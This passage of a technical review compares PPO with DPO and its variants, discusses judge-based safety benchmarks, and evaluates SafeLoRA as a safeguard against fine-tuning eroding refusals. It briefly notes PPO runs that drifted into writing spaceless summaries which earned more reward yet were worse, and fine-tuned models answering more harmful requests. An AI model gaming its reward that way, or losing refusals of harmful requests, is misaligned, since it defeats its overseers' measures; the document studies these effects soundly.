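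The main results in the paper compare PPO from the first row with DPO from the third, which has DPO's best safety score but lower helpfulness. DPO also started from a model with extra fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers, which PPO's starting model apparently lacked. Without that fine-tuning, DPO gave safe answers only 55.4% of the time. PPO's best results are still better than any of DPO's, but the size of its lead depends on the rows compared.

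### The same pairs for both methods

Ivison and colleagues trained Tülu 2 13B, an open model based on Llama 2, with both PPO and DPO on five preference datasets and tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks. They kept the data fixed by training PPO's reward model on the same preference pairs that DPO used.

| Dataset | Average, DPO | Average, PPO | Safety, DPO | Safety, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
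| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 | 67.3 | 79.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 91.9 | 91.8 |

PPO has a higher average than DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points overall, and the difference is statistically significant across the five. Its largest advantages over DPO are in coding (2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but it scores 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. The safety advantage comes from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, where both methods made the model less safe than the SFT model, which scored 91.8, but PPO lowered safety less. Across the other four datasets, DPO is 0.2 points safer on average.

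Ivison and colleagues tuned the two methods more evenly than the other two studies did. In pilot runs on two of the datasets, they tried three values each of DPO's β and learning rate. For PPO, they tried four KL penalties, several batch sizes and up to three passes through the prompts. They don't report the spread across seeds, but they list the UltraFeedback PPO setup twice, with an average of 62.2 in one table and 61.7 in another. If that half-point difference is typical of repeated runs, PPO's lead on HH-RLHF and Nectar could easily be noise, although noise is less likely to explain leads on all five datasets.

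Changing the data mattered much more than changing the algorithm. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 depending on which of 14 datasets was used for training. Replacing PPO's 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised its average from 62.2 to 62.8, and then adding math and coding prompts lowered it to 62.4. On Llama 3 8B, PPO scored 64.9 and DPO 64.1, although one sentence in the paper puts DPO ahead.

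### Details that change what PPO learns

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced an earlier OpenAI experiment on summarizing Reddit posts in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four seeds for each size and the same learning rate for all of them, and listed more than 20 details that must be decided when implementing such a program.

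One implementation detail is the choice of padding token. Training examples differ in length, so programs extend the shorter ones with padding tokens and ignore these when computing the loss. Many programs use the end-of-text token as padding, so the loss also ignores the real end of each summary, and the model never learns to stop. Its summaries continue too long, which can directly affect the score if the judge takes length into account. Huang and colleagues use separate tokens for padding and end of text, and their final models learned to stop.

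The end-of-text token matters again during PPO because the reward model learns to score a summary only at that token. A summary without one therefore has no meaningful score. Huang and colleagues give such summaries a fixed reward of −1, which also discourages rambling. Ivison and colleagues use a large negative number such as −10, but none of the five other programs they examined has such a rule.

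Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so two passes through identical weights give different probabilities. PPO's probability ratios then no longer start at 1, and the KL penalty becomes unreliable. Huang and colleagues therefore turn dropout off.

Reward whitening divides the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. In one study, it made summaries shorter and lowered their win rate, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. Switching this one optional line of code on or off could therefore change PPO's win rate in a comparison with DPO.

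Even with these details settled, PPO sometimes failed. Two runs of the smallest model drifted far from the reference model and wrote summaries without spaces between words. Those runs earned more reward than the others, but the judge preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for the best 6.9-billion-parameter model.

### When two programs disagree about the same model

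Errors also come from outside the PPO code. To save time, most current systems generate answers with one program, such as vLLM, and compute updates with another, such as FSDP or Megatron. The two programs load the same weights but round numbers differently and add them in a different order, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. As a result, *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, answers that seem to come from the current model actually come from a slightly different one.

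The average difference is small, but *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the probabilities of a few tokens differ by up to 1.0. A difference of 1.0 means that one program assigns the token a probability of nearly 1 and the other assigns it nearly 0. *FP8-RL* (2026) warns that the mismatch can make training unstable or cause it to collapse.

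One correction multiplies each token's contribution to the update by a weight, which *QaRL* (2026) writes as

w = π_learner(a|θ_old) / π_sampler(a|θ_old)

The sampler is the program that generates text, and the learner is the program that trains on it. Both use the same model parameters, θ_old. If the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the learner gives it 0.4, the token turns up 25% more often than the learner's probability implies, and an importance weight of 0.8 compensates. Because a few of these weights can be very large, programs usually cap them. Other remedies reduce the mismatch itself. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two: using a more precise number format, FP16, and rewriting the low-level routines so that a result does not depend on which other answers the computer processes at the same time.

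Two groups could run PPO with the same algorithm, data and hyperparameters, and one run might collapse because its number format makes the generation software and the training program compute different probabilities for the same text. Ordinary DPO avoids this mismatch because the training program computes every probability in its loss. A comparison of the two methods could therefore count a fault in the generation software against PPO. Researchers first reported the mismatch in 2025, so it is unclear whether it affected earlier comparisons.

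### The effect of fresh data

PPO and ordinary DPO differ in both their objective and the source of the answers they train on. Online DPO separates these differences by keeping DPO's objective but training on the current model's answers. In the version *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, the model generates several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the program applies the DPO loss to the best and worst. The process then repeats with the updated model. Xu and colleagues' iterative DPO does this in a few large rounds, so their dialogue scores allow a rough estimate of how much of PPO's lead comes from each difference.

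| Change | Dialogue score | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on fixed pairs | 0.611 | |
| Fresh answers, labeled by a reward model | 0.678 | 63% |
| PPO instead of iterative DPO | 0.706 | 26% |
| The three changes to PPO | 0.718 | 11% |

Most of the gain came with the fresh answers, before the objective changed. The 26% does not isolate the effect of the objective either, because PPO also generates fresh answers for every batch and Xu and colleagues tuned it differently. On the safety task, a few rounds of iterative DPO with fresh answers raised the share of safe answers to 99.9%, level with PPO, but helpfulness stayed at −2.96, far below PPO's 1.69.

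There is also weak evidence that fresh answers help within PPO. When Ivison and colleagues generated answers for 512 prompts at a time instead of 64, the later updates in each batch used answers from a slightly outdated model. Training took 12 hours instead of 60, and the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1. The evidence is weak because their two results for the same setup differ by about as much.

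*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) cites several studies in which online training often did better than offline training. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, put 51 algorithms in one codebase and found mixed results. The online methods in the main comparison were versions of GRPO, a relative of PPO. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each one against the group's average reward, so it needs no value network (*Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, 2025). On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 58.0% with one version of GRPO and 49.1% with DPO. Both scores are averages over three seeds, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so the gap is too large to be due to chance.

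The advantage did not carry over to other conditions. On harder math problems, the same GRPO model ranked fourth of five methods, all within 0.54 points of each other. With a smaller model, DPO was ahead on GSM8K by 34.0% to 32.5%. Li ran no online method on the two larger models. Two other versions of GRPO scored 39.6% and 5.2% at 1.5 billion parameters, though from earlier checkpoints. All three versions trained on fresh answers, so fresh data alone doesn't guarantee a good result.

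Li also found a bug in the SFT and DPO runs. The program never passed the seed to the code that shuffles the data, so each method produced identical runs with different seeds. Anyone who trusted those runs would have concluded that the methods had no seed noise.

Huang and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence about the objective itself. They trained reward models and DPO models on the same pairs in the same order, then tested how often each ranked new pairs correctly, using DPO's formula to compute a reward from the language model. DPO was less accurate at all three model sizes and with all four seeds. Neither kind of model generated text during training, so newly generated data can't explain the difference. However, the DPO runs reused the reward model's learning rate, which may not have suited them.

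Fresh data is therefore the best-supported reason for PPO's lead on dialogue and safety. The objective probably also contributes, but no experiment here isolates its effect on the final model. The programming results show that whether PPO has any advantage depends on engineering.

### The case for DPO

Defenders of DPO can accept all this and still prefer it. PPO needs 21 settings and a list of undocumented details, so it will often run with some of them wrong, and its average performance in typical use may be well below its best. PPO with a batch size of 64 did worse on programming than the model it started from. On Llama 3, one of Ivison and colleagues' PPO runs with a different mixture of prompts scored 58.9, below the SFT model's 61.3. On their benchmarks, DPO came within about a point of PPO using settings from earlier work, after a small search found nothing better.

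DPO can also learn from answers that other models wrote. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) counts this as an advantage, because the loss does not depend on how anyone generated the answers. On SafeRLHF and CodeContest, however, DPO did badly when the answers in the data were unlike those its starting model would write. DPO therefore requires care in handling the data, while the care PPO requires is in the code.

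In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, PPO training took three days, plus about ten hours for the reward model, while DPO took nine hours. The computing time for one PPO run is enough for at least eight DPO runs, each on a different preference dataset. The best dataset beat the worst by 9.5 points, while PPO beat DPO by 0.7. A group with a small budget and no good dataset yet would probably gain more from eight DPO runs than from one PPO run.

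## DPO and its variants under one training procedure

DPO is the best-known direct alignment algorithm, meaning one that trains directly on preference pairs. Researchers have published more than 20 variants of it, and the paper that introduces one usually reports that it beats DPO or an earlier variant. *ξ-DPO* (2026), for example, reports a 12% relative improvement in win rate over AlphaDPO on one model, and better results than a carefully tuned version of SimPO. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2026), Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues compared DPO and seven variants under the same training procedure. Most of the differences in performance disappeared, but one group of methods kept a lead on some of the larger models.

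### Scores and rankings

All eight methods give each answer a score and train the model to score preferred answers above rejected ones. In DPO, the score of answer y to prompt x is the log of its probability relative to the reference model:

s(y) = log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

ORPO and ASFT need no reference model. They start from p(y), the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the answer's tokens, and use the log of the odds:

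o(y) = log[p(y)/(1 − p(y))]

SimPO uses log p(y) itself. With y_w preferred to y_l as before, the losses are:

| Method | Loss |
|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(β s(y_w) − β s(y_l)) |
| SimPO | −log σ(β log p(y_w) − β log p(y_l) − γ) |
| ORPO | −log p(y_w) − λ log σ(o(y_w) − o(y_l)) |
| ASFT | −log p(y_w) − λ[log σ(o(y_w)) + log σ(−o(y_l))] |

In SimPO, γ is the margin by which the preferred answer's score should exceed the rejected answer's. In ORPO and ASFT, the first term is the ordinary SFT loss, and λ sets the weight of the preference term. Including the SFT loss lets developers train a base model in one stage, without fine-tuning it on example answers first.

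DPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise methods, because their preference terms depend only on the difference between two scores. ASFT is pointwise, because it raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected response's score separately. Suppose β is 1 and the scores are 2 and 0. DPO's loss is −log σ(2) = 0.13, and stays the same if both scores rise by 1. ASFT's preference loss is −log σ(2) − log σ(0) = 0.82. It rises to 1.36 if the scores are 3 and 1, and falls to 0.63 if they are 1 and −1, although the gap is 2 in every case. Pointwise training therefore changes the general level of the scores as well as the gap between them.

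Gorbatovski and colleagues classify the eight methods by score and by ranking:

| Score | Pairwise | Pointwise |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio to a reference model | DPO, IPO, SimPO | APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO |
| Odds ratio | ORPO | ASFT |

They count SimPO as a ratio method by assuming a reference model that gives every answer the same probability. Cal-DPO is also hard to place, because its loss includes a pairwise term. But at its best settings on the 8B model, its pointwise terms push the two scores toward targets of about 1,700 and −1,700, so the pairwise term has almost no influence.

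### Equalizing the training procedure

The preference terms of ORPO and ASFT already reward the model for making the preferred answer more likely, so Gorbatovski and colleagues suspected that the SFT term was redundant. They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with the UltraFeedback dataset. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares each answer with one from a fixed model. Length control corrects for the judge's bias toward longer answers.

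| Procedure | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|
| One stage from the base model, with the SFT term (original form) | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| Separate SFT stage, then training with the SFT term | 13.4 | 11.4 |
| Separate SFT stage, then training without the SFT term | 24.1 | 16.4 |

DPO scored 23.4 after the same SFT stage, so the original form of ORPO is far behind DPO and the two-stage form is level with it. ORPO scored only 13.4 when the researchers added the SFT stage but kept ORPO's own SFT term, and it caught up with DPO when they also removed that term. They did not try removing the term without adding the stage, so the table doesn't show whether ORPO needs both changes.

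The tuning for ORPO's original form covered three learning rates, four values of λ, and one or two passes through the data. But the best learning rate and λ were the highest tried, so a wider search might have raised ORPO's score above 14.8.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also multiplied the odds scores by β, as DPO does with its own scores. Setting β to 1 gives the original preference loss. In ORPO, each pair's weight in an update is proportional to 1 − σ(β × gap), where the gap is o(y_w) − o(y_l). If the gap is 4, this factor is 0.02 when β is 1 and 0.40 when β is 0.1. With a low β, training therefore keeps widening gaps between answers that the model already ranks correctly.

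Tuning β added 3.46 points to ORPO and 8.27 to ASFT on AlpacaEval 2 with the 8B model. On Reddit summaries with a 3B model, it added 7.0 points to ORPO's win rate and 43.4 to ASFT's. ASFT's win rate after tuning was 87.2%, so about half of it depended on a setting the published method lacks.

For the main comparison, the researchers fine-tuned each model on UltraChat, a dataset of conversations, and then trained it on UltraFeedback with each method. They planned to search at least six values of β and four learning rates per method. For the 8B model, however, they ran SimPO with only one learning rate and skipped the lowest rate for DPO and IPO because those methods' scores had been falling as the rate decreased. Based on the listed ranges, each pairwise method had 7 to 24 settings and each pointwise method had 24 to 36. Any advantage from extra tuning therefore went mostly to the pointwise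 methods, which still scored lower.

### Results at 3 and 8 billion parameters

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The last column averages each method's three best settings.

| Method | Ranking | 3B, best | 8B, best | 8B, top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 | 26.2 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 | 27.1 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 | 27.0 |
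| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 | 25.7 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 | 22.5 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 | 22.5 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 | 22.8 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 | 20.3 |

At 3B, all eight methods score within about a point of each other. At 8B, the pairwise methods score 5.1 points higher on average than the pointwise ones, and the lowest pairwise score is 3.6 points above the highest pointwise score. The order within the pairwise group means little, and no variant has a convincing lead over DPO. ORPO ranks first in the group by its best setting but last by its top three settings. Each setting was trained only once, so ORPO's first place may be partly luck.

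Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the difference between the groups with a permutation test. There are 8!/(4! × 4!) = 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four. The test computes the difference between the group averages for every division, and the one-sided p-value is the share of divisions with a difference at least as large as the observed one. At 8B, every pairwise method beat every pointwise method, so no other division gives as large a difference, and p = 1/70 ≈ 0.014.

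With four methods in each group, the smallest p-value this test can give is 0.014, and the size of the gap doesn't affect it once the groups are fully separated. At 3B, the pairwise methods led by only 1.4 points on ArenaHard, another benchmark with a judge model, and p was again 0.014. On the other 3B measures, p ranged from 0.014 to 0.44. At 8B it was 0.014 on all four measures, but these came from the same eight models, so they are not independent confirmations. A strict correction for four tests would require p below 0.0125, which this test can't reach with groups of this size.

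Other models and tasks provide better support. With Mistral 7B, every pairwise method again beat every pointwise one on AlpacaEval 2 and ArenaHard. The researchers also trained Qwen 2.5 models on math problems, which can be scored without a judge because each answer is either right or wrong. At 7B, the two groups' scores overlapped. At 14B, the pairwise methods averaged between 31.5% and 32.8% across six benchmarks, and the pointwise methods between 30.8% and 31.0%.

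The original eight methods differ in more than the type of ranking, so the most direct test used the same score in both a pairwise and a pointwise loss. With the score from a variant called AlphaPO, the pairwise version got 31.6% on the math benchmarks at 14B and the pointwise version got 29.2%. With the score from another variant, f-DPO, they got 28.4% and 27.5%. The pairwise versions also led at 7B, but by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. The evidence that the type of score matters less than the type of ranking is weaker, because only two of the methods, ORPO and ASFT, use odds ratios.

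Learning rates may explain part of the 8B gap. APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO did best at the lowest rate tried, and DPO and IPO did best at the highest, so all five might improve at rates outside that range. The net effect on the gap is unknown.

### Why pairwise methods might do better

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to prompt bias, the tendency of all answers to one prompt to score high or low. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves a pairwise loss unchanged, so pairwise training has no direct reason to alter this bias. The derivative of ASFT's preference loss with respect to such a shift, with β = 1, is

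σ(o(y_w)) + σ(o(y_l)) − 1

For scores of 3 and 1, this equals 0.68, so training pushes both scores down. It is zero for scores of 1 and −1. The researchers hypothesize that pointwise training uses part of the model's capacity to remove prompt bias, which leaves less for pairs that are hard to rank. The methods should perform alike on easy tasks, where the model has enough capacity for both, and on very hard tasks, where it has too little to remove much bias. The gap should therefore be largest on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

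They tested this by training tiny neural networks on artificial pairs, with 1,000 seeds per configuration. Without prompt bias in the data, all the losses gave the same accuracy. They then introduced bias by adding 0.9 to both scores for half of the prompts. Networks with one hidden unit showed little difference between pairwise and pointwise losses, those with three units did better with pairwise losses, and the difference vanished above four units. Pointwise training also removed more of the bias. The real 8B models showed a similar difference in prompt bias, but the results at 3B were mixed.

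The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but the link to real models depends on difficulty labels chosen after the results were known. Gorbatovski and colleagues treat summarization with the 3B model as easy, UltraFeedback with the same model as hard, and UltraFeedback with the 8B model as intermediate. Without a separate measure of difficulty, the hypothesis could fit almost any pattern of gaps. A stronger test would be to predict in advance the model size at which the gap on UltraFeedback should close. The derivative shows only that pointwise losses push scores up or down together, not that this uses capacity the model needs for ranking. The analysis also assumes a fixed set of pairs, so it may not apply to methods that train on answers generated during training.

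### Whether the equalized methods are still the originals

ORPO was attractive because it needed only one training stage and no reference model. The version that matches DPO has two stages, no SFT term and an extra hyperparameter. Gorbatovski and colleagues present these changes as a way to compare methods consistently, so their result is about ORPO's preference loss. A defender of the original could still say that they compared DPO with a method nobody had proposed. Someone who runs ORPO in its published form on this data should expect a score closer to 14.8 than to 24.1.

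The changes are smaller than they look, however. Adding β amounts to tuning a constant that ORPO fixes at 1, much like tuning Adam's ε. Removing the SFT term is close to setting λ very high, which makes the preference term dominate the loss. ORPO already includes λ, and its best value in the one-stage search was the highest tried.

The separate SFT stage requires extra training, but perhaps not much. When the researchers varied the amount of UltraChat data used for SFT, most methods reached at least 95% of their full-data score with 5–10% of the data, or roughly 10,000 to 21,000 conversations. One-stage training therefore offers only a modest saving to a developer who can assemble that many examples.

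Gorbatovski and colleagues report results for both the original and modified versions of ORPO and ASFT. As with TRPO+, the modified version's results help explain why one method outperforms another, while the original's results show the performance a user would get.

### Other comparisons of DPO variants

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, tuned 17 algorithms with equal budgets, trying three values for each of three hyperparameters. They trained a 2B model on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The table shows win rates against the SFT model, as judged by a 7B model. KTO is a variant that learns from individual answers marked good or bad.

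| Method | Summaries | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |

In Spangher and colleagues' results, DPO and IPO tie on summaries but are 18 points apart on Anthropic's data. With 200 prompts per comparison, the standard error of that gap is about 5 points, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain it. Both methods are pairwise, and Gorbatovski and colleagues found them only 1.4 points apart at 8B. The two papers may disagree because Spangher and colleagues' DPO collected new preferences during training, while they do not describe their IPO that way. If IPO trained on fixed pairs, the gap would partly measure the benefit of fresh data. Their hyperparameter search may also have differed from its description, because several of the best settings use a learning rate of 0.0000005, which is not among the three values listed.

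Li trained a 1.5B model on school math problems with 20 methods, including DPO, using five seeds for each. All runs used one codebase, and the methods were not individually tuned. DPO averaged 49.8%. ORPO scored highest at 53.9%, but no variant was significantly better than DPO after correction for 19 comparisons. This is weak evidence that the variants are equal. With five seeds per method, and assuming both methods have DPO's standard deviation of 2.3 points, a variant would need a true lead of nearly 8 points over DPO to pass the corrected test 80% of the time. Li's estimate that the design could detect a one-point lead is much too optimistic.

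SimPO was the only method significantly different from DPO, at 38.2%, and its settings probably explain much of the deficit. Li set β to 0.1 and γ to 0.5. In SimPO, the preferred answer reaches the margin only when its average log probability per token exceeds the rejected answer's by γ/β, which is 5 here, so its tokens must be e⁵, or about 148, times as likely on geometric average. Gorbatovski and colleagues used a ratio of 0.5, as SimPO's designers recommend, which reduces the factor to about 1.6. On math problems with larger models from the same family as Li's, they found SimPO did best with β at 20, which is 200 times Li's value.

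But at 7B, with the same settings, SimPO ranked first, scoring 85.8% to DPO's 83.9%. Li attributes the reversal to model size and reports that SimPO's answers at 7B followed the required format unusually well. The ranking of untuned methods on small models is therefore a poor guide to their ranking on larger ones.

Default settings can be just as misleading for DPO itself. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) estimates that the best combination of learning rate and β tested would beat the worst in 84.5% of comparisons. That is a larger gap than DPO's improvement over the SFT model, which corresponds to a win rate of 73.3%. Good settings did not transfer reliably between model sizes or datasets. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments, DPO's best β ranged from 0.003 to 0.1. A variant with tuned settings could therefore beat DPO at a fixed β by a large margin without having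 a better loss.

### Whether win rates measure safety

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested models on general instructions, summaries and math problems. None of their benchmarks scores harmlessness, so their results don't show whether pairwise methods make a model safer. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, compared judged win rates with results from a collection of safety benchmarks. They started from a Llama 3 8B model fine-tuned on UltraChat and applied five methods to it.

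| Method after SFT | Arena-Hard win rate | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 47.9 |
| ORPO | 11.5 | 43.1 |
| KTO | 10.6 | 47.4 |
| RDPO | 13.6 | 47.4 |
| DPO | 13.8 | 46.8 |
| IPO | 15.7 | 48.5 |

Every method more than doubled the win rate, but only IPO raised the safety score, by 0.6 points, and ORPO lowered it by 4.8. Small differences in safety are doubtful because the paper also gives a safety score of 48.5 for what appears to be the same DPO model. That discrepancy is too small to explain ORPO's drop.

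Feuer and colleagues also asked four judge models to rate answers on separate criteria. On average, the judges' overall preferences correlated at 0.999 with their style ratings and at 0.73 with their safety ratings. Inserting a factual error into each answer lowered the win rate by 13%, while making the tone sarcastic lowered it by 96%. These results come from Arena-Hard, one of the benchmarks on which pairwise methods beat pointwise ones at 8B. That lead could therefore be largely due to style, although the math results show that pairwise training can also help where style doesn't affect the score.

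Asking a judge about safety directly is an improvement, but *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that such judges can favor an answer because it comes first or second. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025), Janiak, Moska and colleagues checked their judge against people, who agreed with 98.4% of its safety verdicts. They trained Llama 7B on general and safety data using PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO, then measured how often each model answered harmful requests, refused harmless ones or gave otherwise harmful answers. PPO and DPO were the safest and ORPO the least safe, especially on prompts from datasets not used in training.

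ORPO may have ranked last because of the training procedure. Janiak and colleagues started every method from an SFT model, and they describe ORPO's loss as including the SFT term. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments, that combination scored 13.4 on AlpacaEval 2, lower than both the original one-stage form and the version without the SFT term. Retraining ORPO without the SFT term on the same safety data would show whether its preference loss caused the low ranking.

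## Safeguards for language models that are fine-tuned

A language model trained to decline harmful requests can lose some of that behavior when someone fine-tunes it again, even for a harmless purpose. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), two 7B models answered more harmful requests after training on math problems, sentiment labels or code, and the increase was larger when the training data also contained harmful examples. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) cites about ten proposed safeguards against this. Comparing them is difficult because a safeguard could preserve safety perfectly by blocking all further learning, which would defeat the purpose of fine-tuning.

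### How SafeLoRA works

SafeLoRA repairs a model after LoRA fine-tuning and needs no further data or training. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, assume that the difference between a chat model and the base model it came from shows which weight changes made it safe. For each layer they compute

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

where W_aligned holds the chat model's weights and W_unaligned the base model's. V also contains everything else the chat model learned, such as how to follow instructions.

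Fine-tuning with LoRA adds an update ΔW to the layer. SafeLoRA multiplies this update by

C = VVᵀ/‖V‖

where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. It then computes the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, CΔW replaces ΔW. Otherwise the layer keeps its original update.

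Suppose a layer can change in only two directions, and V is 0.5 in the first and 0 in the second. C halves the first component of an update and removes the second. It turns an update of (1, 3) into (0.5, 0), which has a similarity of 0.32 to the original. With a threshold of 0.35, SafeLoRA replaces the original update with (0.5, 0). An update of (3, 1) has a similarity of 0.95, so SafeLoRA leaves it unchanged.

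In this example, the replacement also shortens the update from 3.2 to 0.5, and any smaller update leaves more of the original model intact. A useful baseline would shrink the ordinary LoRA update by the same amount without changing its direction, but Hsu and colleagues' main comparison does not include such a baseline.

The paper motivates SafeLoRA with an exact projection, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, and introduces C as a faster approximation. If V is square and invertible, the exact formula gives the identity matrix and leaves the update unchanged, while C still rescales it. Hsu and colleagues found that both versions reduced harm, so V may not have been invertible in practice, or rounding may have affected the result.

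### Weak baselines and high learning rates

Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca, a set of about 50,000 harmless instructions with answers. They compared SafeLoRA with SafeInstr, which adds examples of safe answers to the training data, and BEA, which adds examples that tie safe answers to a secret prompt. GPT-4 scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 1 (safest) to 5.

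| Method | Harmfulness score | Answers without a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA only | 2.25 | 86.7% |
| SafeInstr | 2.04 | 80.0% |
| BEA | 2.56 | 83.3% |
| SafeLoRA | 1.09 | 6.7% |

SafeLoRA outperforms the baselines by a very wide margin on Alpaca, but the baselines were trained with too few safe examples to have much chance of doing well. In every experiment, Hsu and colleagues added only ten, a number they set at 10% of a separate set of 100 harmful examples. Ten is 0.02% of Alpaca, whereas they describe SafeInstr as effective with 3%, or about 1,500 examples here. When they trained on the 100 harmful examples alone, the ten safe ones were a meaningful share, and SafeInstr and SafeLoRA both scored 1.06. They reasonably count the need for enough safe data as a drawback of the baselines, but the Alpaca result doesn't show how well SafeInstr works with the recommended amount.

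SafeLoRA's settings changed from test to test. For models fine-tuned on harmful data, Hsu and colleagues replaced the updates in every layer. For models fine-tuned on a mixture of dialogue summaries and harmful data, they replaced the updates in about 11% of the layers in Llama 2 and 35% in Llama 3. *SafeMERGE* (2025), which introduces a competing method, tunes SafeLoRA's threshold between 0.1 and 1.0. A comparison that used one threshold for every model could easily underrate SafeLoRA.

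The learning rate determines how much fine-tuning damages a model's safety. Hsu and colleagues left Llama 3 out of the Alpaca test because, at an appropriate learning rate, the share of answers without a refusal rose by only about 3%. A higher learning rate harmed safety more but also made the model much less useful. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) reports that a better learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps reduced unsafe responses from 16% to about 5% without any special safeguard. A safeguard tested only on badly tuned models can therefore get credit for preventing damage that better settings would have avoided.

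*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues that there are theoretical limits on how far tuning can reduce the conflict between safety and capability. Both positions can be right, because there may be a best achievable combination of safety and capability that many published runs fall well short of.

### LoRA and SafeLoRA under two checkpoint rules

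In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) point out that SafeLoRA and a similar method, SaLoRA, were tested in their respective papers with different trained layers, training settings, harmful questions and judges. The published scores therefore can't show which method is better. To study SafeLoRA more systematically, they fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen chat models on five datasets, using four LoRA settings and five epochs. Four of the datasets have answers that a program can check. For each model and checkable dataset, this gave 20 checkpoints with LoRA and 20 with SafeLoRA.

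They measured accuracy on the task. They also had the models respond to 1,840 harmful requests and measured the share of responses that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, judged harmful. They reported the most accurate checkpoint for LoRA, and both the most accurate and the safest checkpoints for SafeLoRA. Each cell in the table below gives accuracy, then the share of harmful responses, both in percent. Science10k contains science questions, and BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about short texts.

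| Model and dataset | Before fine-tuning | LoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 45.9 / 5.1 | 68.5 / 6.9 | 67.8 / 3.2 | 49.7 / 2.5 |
| Llama 8B, Science10k | 48.1 / 5.1 | 74.1 / 3.6 | 69.9 / 6.7 | 67.7 / 3.3 |
| Llama 8B, BoolQ | 72.0 / 5.1 | 90.8 / 7.8 | 90.7 / 10.0 | 90.4 / 7.1 |
| Qwen 8B, Science10k | 23.7 / 6.8 | 77.7 / 5.7 | 75.9 / 9.7 | 67.8 / 6.6 |

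On GSM8K, SafeLoRA's safest checkpoint has the lowest harmful share but keeps only 17% of LoRA's accuracy gain. Its most accurate checkpoint keeps 97% of the gain and still has less than half LoRA's harmful share. SafeLoRA works well here, but someone who saw only the safest checkpoint would think it had almost undone the fine-tuning.

With Llama 8B on Science10k and BoolQ, whether SafeLoRA is safer than LoRA depends on the checkpoint. SafeLoRA is slightly safer at its safest checkpoint but clearly less safe at its most accurate one. With Qwen 8B on Science10k, it is less accurate and less safe than LoRA at both checkpoints. The difference in harm is four points at the most accurate checkpoints, which is more than four standard errors, but only 0.9 points at SafeLoRA's safest checkpoint, which is about one standard error. These standard errors include only the error from the limited number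 of prompts.

SafeLoRA is safer than LoRA in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and checkable dataset when judged by its safest checkpoint, and in 11 when judged by its most accurate one. One of those 11 differences is only 0.02 points. Best-checkpoint bias inflates the count of 15, because the researchers picked the lowest of SafeLoRA's 20 harm scores and did not do the same for LoRA. Their claim that SafeLoRA improved safety for both Llama models on all four datasets holds only for its safest checkpoints.

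### Fixing capability before comparing safety

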